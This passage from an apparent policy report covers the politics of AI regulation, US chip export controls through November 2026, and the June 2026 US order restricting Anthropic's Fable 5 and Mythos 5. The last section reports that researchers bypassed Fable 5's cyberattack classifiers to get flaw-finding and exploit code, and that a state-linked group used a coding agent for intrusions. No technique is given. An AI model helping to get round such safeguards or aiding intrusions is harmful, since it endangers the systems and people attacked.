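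Regulatory tradition explains some differences that access to compute cannot. The United States and China are both suppliers but regulate AI very differently. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the American approach to technology as market-driven, the European as rights-oriented and the Chinese as state-led, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The second part of that comparison notes that an American policy framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, which fits the market-driven tradition. Another scholar, Wenlong Li, objects that such labels hide conflicts within each country and the gap between written law and enforcement. The labels also do little to explain sudden changes, because traditions change slowly.

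The effect of industry lobbying is hard to separate from that of compute access, because a country with frontier developers has more to lose from strict rules and also has rich companies that can lobby against them. But companies do not always oppose regulation. In both the ozone and acid rain negotiations, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries with pollution-control technology to sell favoured stricter rules. Companies that sell AI testing or security could also have an interest in stricter rules. Evidence that lobbying is a separate cause would have to show governments doing what their companies wanted even when the country as a whole stood to lose.

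Political leaders can also override both interests and officials. Britain's environment department was willing to sign a 1985 protocol on sulphur emissions, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Experts interviewed about climate policy in five rich countries described political leaders as one of the most decisive influences in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan.

The clearest evidence against a purely compute-based explanation comes from early 2025, when American and British policy both moved away from the broad safety agenda of the previous two years, although the two countries' compute positions had barely changed. A new president had taken office in the United States, but Britain had the same government before and after its shift, so a change of government cannot explain both cases. British ministers may have been responding to Washington. The climate interviews found that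 international pressure had influenced British policy in that case, though this is only a parallel.

The interest-based model could still hold if governments in 2025 began to expect less harm or higher costs. But if expectations can shift with every election, the model can be made to fit any policy after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to measure those expectations before looking at the policies.

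American states offer another way to study domestic politics. They share the same export law and national access to chips, so neither can explain why their AI policies differ, although some states have more AI companies and data centres than others. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* compares states with high and low activity on AI policy, using factors such as income, the governor's party and how residents vote.

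### Attempts to measure the link

Opinion research comes closest to a test across countries with different positions. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

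People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules. In the two supplier countries, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. This would be expected if people in supplier states wanted to keep their country's advantage, but seven countries are too few to rule out coincidence.

A country's compute position does not explain attitudes to safety in the same way. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. The two suppliers, the United States and China, therefore differed widely. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people put more weight on growth in countries that are at an earlier stage of development and have significant AI industries.

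Left-right ideology made no difference to which regulations people chose. This makes ideology a weaker explanation for public attitudes, though it may still divide the politicians who make policy. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American government's approach to be the furthest from what citizens, including Americans, want. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first, so governments may be listening to a narrower group than the public.

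Broader comparisons of national AI policy describe both compute and rules but do not estimate how one affects the other. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats computing capacity as background and states that it does not determine the quality of regulation. This leaves open whether capacity affects which rules a government wants. Tran compares the United States, China and France using 72 sources chosen for their relevance, but does not set out to test whether compute shapes policy.

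A better test would compare governments' votes and proposals on the same rule before and after their access to compute changed. Researchers would also have to decide how much compute counts as high access. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their categories become less reliable when countries differ little. Most countries outside the United States and China have so little compute that any dividing line would be partly arbitrary.

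## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls can change a country's access to compute faster than any building programme. Since 19 November 2026, a Malaysian company has needed a licence from the United States Department of Commerce to fill a data centre with Nvidia's best chips, while an American company building in Malaysia needs no licence if it reports monthly. The Malaysian government had no part in that decision. The United States has rewritten its controls on AI chips several times since October 2022.

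### From the chip's rating to checks after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export licence. It rates them by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

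990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers gets the same rating for both. Chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more need a US licence for export to China. Some chips with lower ratings also need one if they have a high performance density (TPP divided by the area of the silicon). Without the density test, a company could avoid the licence requirement by selling several small chips to do the work of one large one.

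American law applies to these chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The October 2022 rules covered goods made outside the United States with certain American technology, software or equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022). Factories that make advanced chips depend on such equipment.

An exporter applies for a licence by naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. Officials then follow the review policy the bureau has published for the destination. They refuse nearly every application under a presumption of denial, weigh each one under case-by-case review, and normally grant the licence under a presumption of approval. The bureau can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without amending the list of controlled chips.

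Licences usually carry conditions on who may use the chips and how the buyer must protect them. After delivery, the US Bureau of Industry and Security can demand records and fine companies that break the conditions. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology. It cannot switch the chips off, and it may not know where they are, because a buyer can resell them or move them across a border.

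Some members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location and to report any diversion. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### The rules up to January 2025

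The October 2022 rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment China would need to make its own. Unlike most earlier controls, they were unilateral, targeted one country and applied to largely commercial goods. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had argued shortly before that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough. In the speech, quoted by Mondaq, he said of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

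The 2022 limit combined a chip's processing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated as fast as before but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection test with performance density and extended its licensing to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 to fit under the new limits.

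The bureau then extended its controls to the parts and services that chip designers need. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures by which the factories that make and package chips check their customers.

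### The AI Diffusion rule

Also in January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, among them China and Russia, faced near-total denial. More than a hundred others, from Poland and Switzerland to India and the United Arab Emirates, came under a national cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing the cap by the rating of an H100 gives:

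790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Newer chips have higher ratings, so a country buying them would have received fewer chips for the same computing capacity. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap. Companies that met American security standards could apply for larger allowances of their own. A government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

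Few countries would have reached the cap of 50,000 chips. The mid-sized country with $300 million to spend could afford about 8,600, roughly a sixth of that. But the cap was half the size of what Woodward and Rogoyski treat as a normal frontier cluster, so even a rich country in the middle group could not have built one unless it or its companies obtained special terms.

Governments that had no plans for such a cluster also objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, although companies in the single market are supposed to be free to build anywhere in it. An investor choosing between Germany and Poland would have had a reason to prefer Germany, and no Polish policy could have changed that. Poland was also a military ally of the United States, and its government had to explain at home why Washington trusted it less than Germany. American chip companies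 objected to losing sales and warned that the capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

In May 2025, amid these protests, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials argued that it burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Most of the rule's text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, though writers often date its rescission to the 2025 announcement. Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure during those 18 months which parts still mattered.

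### Licensed sales to China

The new administration was at first stricter towards China. In April 2025 it required licences even for the H20, but it relented that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processing rating as the H100 but has larger and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It moved exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips rated below 21,000 TPP, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, while Nvidia's later Blackwell and Rubin chips do not. The exporter has to certify that:

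- sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment before it leaves;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

The chips also incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). The conditions protect American supply and are meant to keep the chips away from military users, but none requires the buyer to test the models it trains.

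Chinese buyers of the H200 needed Beijing's consent as well as Washington's, and Beijing restricted imports to steer its technology companies towards domestic processors. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*).

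By August, ByteDance and Tencent were receiving chips under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance of chips, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, a figure that covers the whole Hopper generation, not only the H200. Financial Express also relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Even if all the quarter's sales were of those chips, each would have sold for about $4,000, a small fraction of the going price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

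On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had lost his post as chief executive the week before. He regained it on 23 November with Trump's help, so the halt may not last.

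### The Gulf agreements and the American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has replaced national caps with individual deals. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a data-centre campus of up to 5 gigawatts in the Emirates. The Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and invest in data centres in the United States.

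In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so each company's allowance comes to at least 1.1 billion TPP, compared with the Diffusion rule's standard cap of 790 million for an entire country.

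The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is meant to increase sales abroad. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and public finance. The companies still have to comply with export controls, so one part of the Commerce Department may promote a sale that another part has not yet licensed.

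The deal with each of these buyers is meant to keep American technology from reaching China and to keep customers buying from American suppliers. As in the linked deals described earlier, buyers accept duties in exchange for access, but these duties cover the security of the hardware, not the safety of the models.

### The curbs of November 2026

Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to end most of these rentals. The rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

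A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A developer running 750 chips at 40% of their peak would need eight months to train a 70-billion-parameter model that 10,000 chips could train in 18 days. The threshold therefore allows modest use without a licence, but not training near the frontier. Sites that pool their capacity count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the operator reports them.

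The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre's customers change and its Chinese business passes the threshold, the operator must obtain authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were over the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Exporters must collect information on how each data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If an operator refuses to provide it, officials presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington has added a panopticon to its chokepoint, since foreign data centres must now disclose their customer lists to continue receiving chips.

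The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The government can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but several other law firms mention only the five. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This exemption makes it easier for the five countries to rent chips from an American cloud company than to own them, which pushes their governments towards the less secure form of access.

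The affected governments have little room to refuse. Washington may impose import restrictions or stricter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that Singapore said it was studying the measure and talking to American officials. The week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This is one of the clearer cases of a dependent state making rules under pressure over its access to chips, although Malaysia may also have wanted the information for its own purposes.

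A court may strike down all or part of the rule. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, and this suggests it doubted that existing law was enough. Its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The bureau also claims that an older control has always covered data centres whose main remote user is a Chinese company, though Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable. It invites companies that read the law more narrowly to report themselves.

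### China's controls on minerals

China controls materials that the American chip and defence industries need. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths during a dispute over tariffs, and it widened those restrictions in October.

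Washington backed down from parts of the trade war under this pressure. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, China suspended the mineral ban and the October measures for about a year. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the two governments then kept to a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. American officials complained that magnets were arriving more slowly than promised.

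The November rule broke with that understanding, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. On 24 November, however, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirmed that the ban on sales to American military users remained. The general licensing requirements also remained, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The truce expires on 10 January, so China can restore the full ban within weeks if the talks fail. Meanwhile, its licensing officials can still delay individual shipments.

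Using this leverage has a drawback for China too, because each restriction on minerals gives other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, just as American controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese companies behave as though American chips are hard to replace. Beijing eased its own import limits in July because of a shortage of training capacity, even though it wanted companies to buy domestic chips. When Washington restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Shares in two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by more than 6% the next day. Lau has an interest in looser controls, and one day's trading shows only what investors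 expected, but both, like Beijing's decision in July, suggest that American chips are hard to replace.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling. On that forecast, channels that the earlier rules had left open or failed to police would have supplied close to 40% of the total. The smuggling estimate is uncertain because smugglers hide their sales.

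Researchers have recently reported numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If the method is sound, it identifies the type of chip but not how the developer obtained it. A model trained on rented chips in Malaysia would presumably carry the same pattern as one trained on smuggled chips in Shenzhen, and renting might have been legal before November.

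According to James, Chinese-made chips had taken over China's home market by August 2026. Shares in SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% after the November rule because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. American controls were not the only cause of this shift. Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, and it kept out H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Chinese factories still cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so winning the home market does not mean their chips match the best foreign ones.

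American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on compute even without export controls, so the size of the American lead does not show how much effect the controls have had. To measure that effect, researchers would need to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought in a free market and subtract what they obtained by every route. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the controls have made large training runs harder and more expensive for Chinese developers, while giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve.

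### The security case and the effect on safety talks

The first argument for export controls is that a rival state could use the compute to do harm. The official reasons in 2022 included weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and human rights abuses. Advanced chips have many military and civilian uses, and sellers can seldom tell which use a buyer intends, so the rules restrict the chips themselves. Supporters can also argue that a longer lead gives American developers time to test their models without fearing that China will overtake them if they pause. That argument depends on developers using the time for testing, which no export control requires.

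The H200 policy rests on a different view of security. Kessler argued that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", meaning that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips are not helping to improve a rival's. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead would rule out selling the H200, while Kessler's argument supports selling it as long as the United States keeps better chips for itself. Because Washington has moved between these positions, foreign governments have good reason to doubt that any particular licence will last.

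The main diplomatic objection to the controls is that they make it harder for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to discuss shared dangers. The two countries were about to hold their first dialogue on AI safety when the November rule appeared, and The Business Times reported that the hardware dispute might affect the talks. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry. Officials who believe this may suspect that a limit on training proposed as a safety measure has the same purpose.

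The first results were milder than this objection suggests. At the Shenzhen talks, both governments called for more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and neither walked out. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi was relying on Trump to prevent further controls. Xi therefore had a reason to stay friendly whatever he thought of the safety agenda, so a warm summit is weak evidence that the controls did no harm.

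The objection also depends on chips and safety being negotiated together. So far the two governments have traded restraint on chips for minerals, and neither is known to have offered the other hardware in return for safety commitments.

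## The June 2026 withdrawal of two American models from foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied its export-control law, which it had been using on chips, to two AI models that people around the world were using online. By the end of that night the developer had cut off every customer, including Americans.

### Nineteen days without the models

The developer, Anthropic, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests likely to help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners to use in defending computer systems, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

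Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). In American export law, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a ministry in London, a student on a visa in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

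Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, checking logins on the developer's own site would not have been enough, because many people reach a model through another company's software, which passes their requests on automatically. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Customers lost its best models but could still use older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

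On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

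The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The department acted after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for government testing.

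Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the licence requirement was gone, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for its remaining partners at home and abroad. These partners apparently still needed the government's informal consent.

### Whether using a model is an export

Earlier controls covered things that a supplier sends across a border, such as chips or files containing a model's weights. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. A Fable 5 user receives only answers, not weights or source code.

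Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other provision, a regulation, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

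Either provision applies only if the model is a controlled item and giving someone access to it is an export. The department's deemed export doctrine treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. Three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also put the remote use of cloud software outside export law.

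The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If answers can transfer much of what a model can do, using a model is closer to receiving it than it first appears. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from compiled software, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled software.

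The worldwide scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for a fear of foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person in every country. A rule about military intelligence in China and Russia is a poor reason to cut off users elsewhere, such as a Canadian law office.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on whether access to a model is an export. The bureau's November rule on rented chips raises a similar doubt about its authority over remote use.

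### Documented and reported reasons

Lutnick cited his legal powers in the letter but did not explain the danger. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* cites an administration official who said that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release without success. Anthropic later confirmed that the government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. Both sides therefore agree that the report exists, but they dispute how much it mattered.

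Anthropic thinks the bypass mattered very little. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the company repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), also says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

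Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it had just filed to sell shares to the public and badly needed the order lifted. But it named the models it used, so the government could repeat the comparison. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI, the American testing institute, as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought better of the safeguards than the order implied.

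The other explanations have weaker support. One is the claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which comes from a single source and which Anthropic says officials never raised (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Another is that Anthropic shared the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* repeats this without naming a source.

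Some commentators saw the order as a punishment. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That quarrel is well documented, but its connection to the June order is an inference from the timing and the bad feeling on both sides.

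### The security argument

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports much of the government's concern. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards added, so if those safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account would have the same abilities.

In September 2025 Anthropic had already detected a group that it linked to the Chinese state using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempts succeeded, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

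The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. By this reasoning, a short delay has some value even if rivals soon catch up, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. The administration also says it tried persuasion first. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

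Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts disagreed in an open letter, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. The disagreement is partly about what a government should measure. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk test, based on what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, from a capability test, based only on whether the model can do something dangerous. The incremental-risk test spares companies from pointless restrictions, but the capability test is easier to apply and lets a government act before a capability spreads and can no longer be taken back.

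Later tests suggest that the best closed models had capabilities worth protecting. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 on average, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap indicates what an attacker might gain if every safeguard failed. The bypass that Amazon reported exposed far less, if Anthropic's tests are right. The government therefore had good reason to worry about Mythos-class models in general, but Amazon's report was a weak reason to act.

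The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, the order would have cut off British cyber agencies while leaving American hackers with access. An order limited to China and Russia would have been closer to the regulation that Lutnick cited, although users there could have evaded it through intermediaries in other countries.

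### Reactions from allies and American critics

The leaders of the G7, including Trump, were due to meet at Évian in the French Alps a few days later. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president said publicly that Europe's governments could not depend on models that might disappear from one day to the next. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate to succeed him, spoke of "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying, companies were testing and hospitals were piloting. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technological sovereignty at the European Commission, called the cutoff "another wake-up call".

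The order strengthened a policy that the Commission and Canada already had. The Commission had proposed a package of sovereignty measures earlier that month, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims the week before.

In Asia the clearest responses came from companies. China's Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents these releases as replies to Washington. No developer can train a competitive model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of Z.ai's release.

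Many American critics focused on the damage to exports. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. European customers began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two data-transfer agreements with the United States. Kerry fears a repeat because the June order also treated allies as adversaries. The Snowden case suggests that distrust could last for years, but customers may not leave quickly, since American companies still supply most of Europe's cloud services.

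Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said that denying Britain access to an American model contradicted the administration's policy of licensing advanced chips for China. The two decisions are consistent if officials think a finished model with strong hacking abilities is more dangerous than the hardware to train one, but Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter.

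Some observers partly blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Others thought the government had been too credulous. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that export controls work when they rest on evidence, and that if officials had such evidence in intelligence channels, they should have released some of it.

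### A safety measure that cut off allied defenders

Governments usually handle access to compute and the safety of models in separate policies, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department addressed both in a single letter. It restricted two American models because it judged them dangerous, so foreign organisations that could have used them for protection lost access. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The order made no exception for allied bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

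Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if attackers have frontier models and such a country's defenders do not, the country is in the position of a poorly funded organisation with outdated systems. They add that this is mostly a future risk, since attackers still get into most networks through basic failings such as unpatched software. A country that lost Mythos 5 for three weeks in 2026 therefore probably suffered little direct harm. The loss would matter more if its agencies had come to depend on the model to find flaws, and the order gave them a reason to avoid that dependence.

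Private companies can exclude allies too. Anthropic first offered an earlier version of Mythos for review only to selected American partners, and foreign diplomats complained to Kerry. A government that depends on these models needs both the company and Washington to keep access open. It may have no legal claim if Washington cuts off access, because a provider that obeys a government order has not failed to perform its contract in the ordinary sense. Customers who lost the models in June usually had no remedy in their contracts.

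Foreign governments also could not tell what would satisfy Washington, because the department had published no criteria. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested all of them against one standard, and what would lead it to restore access. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure in the 2018 act. Kessler said in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

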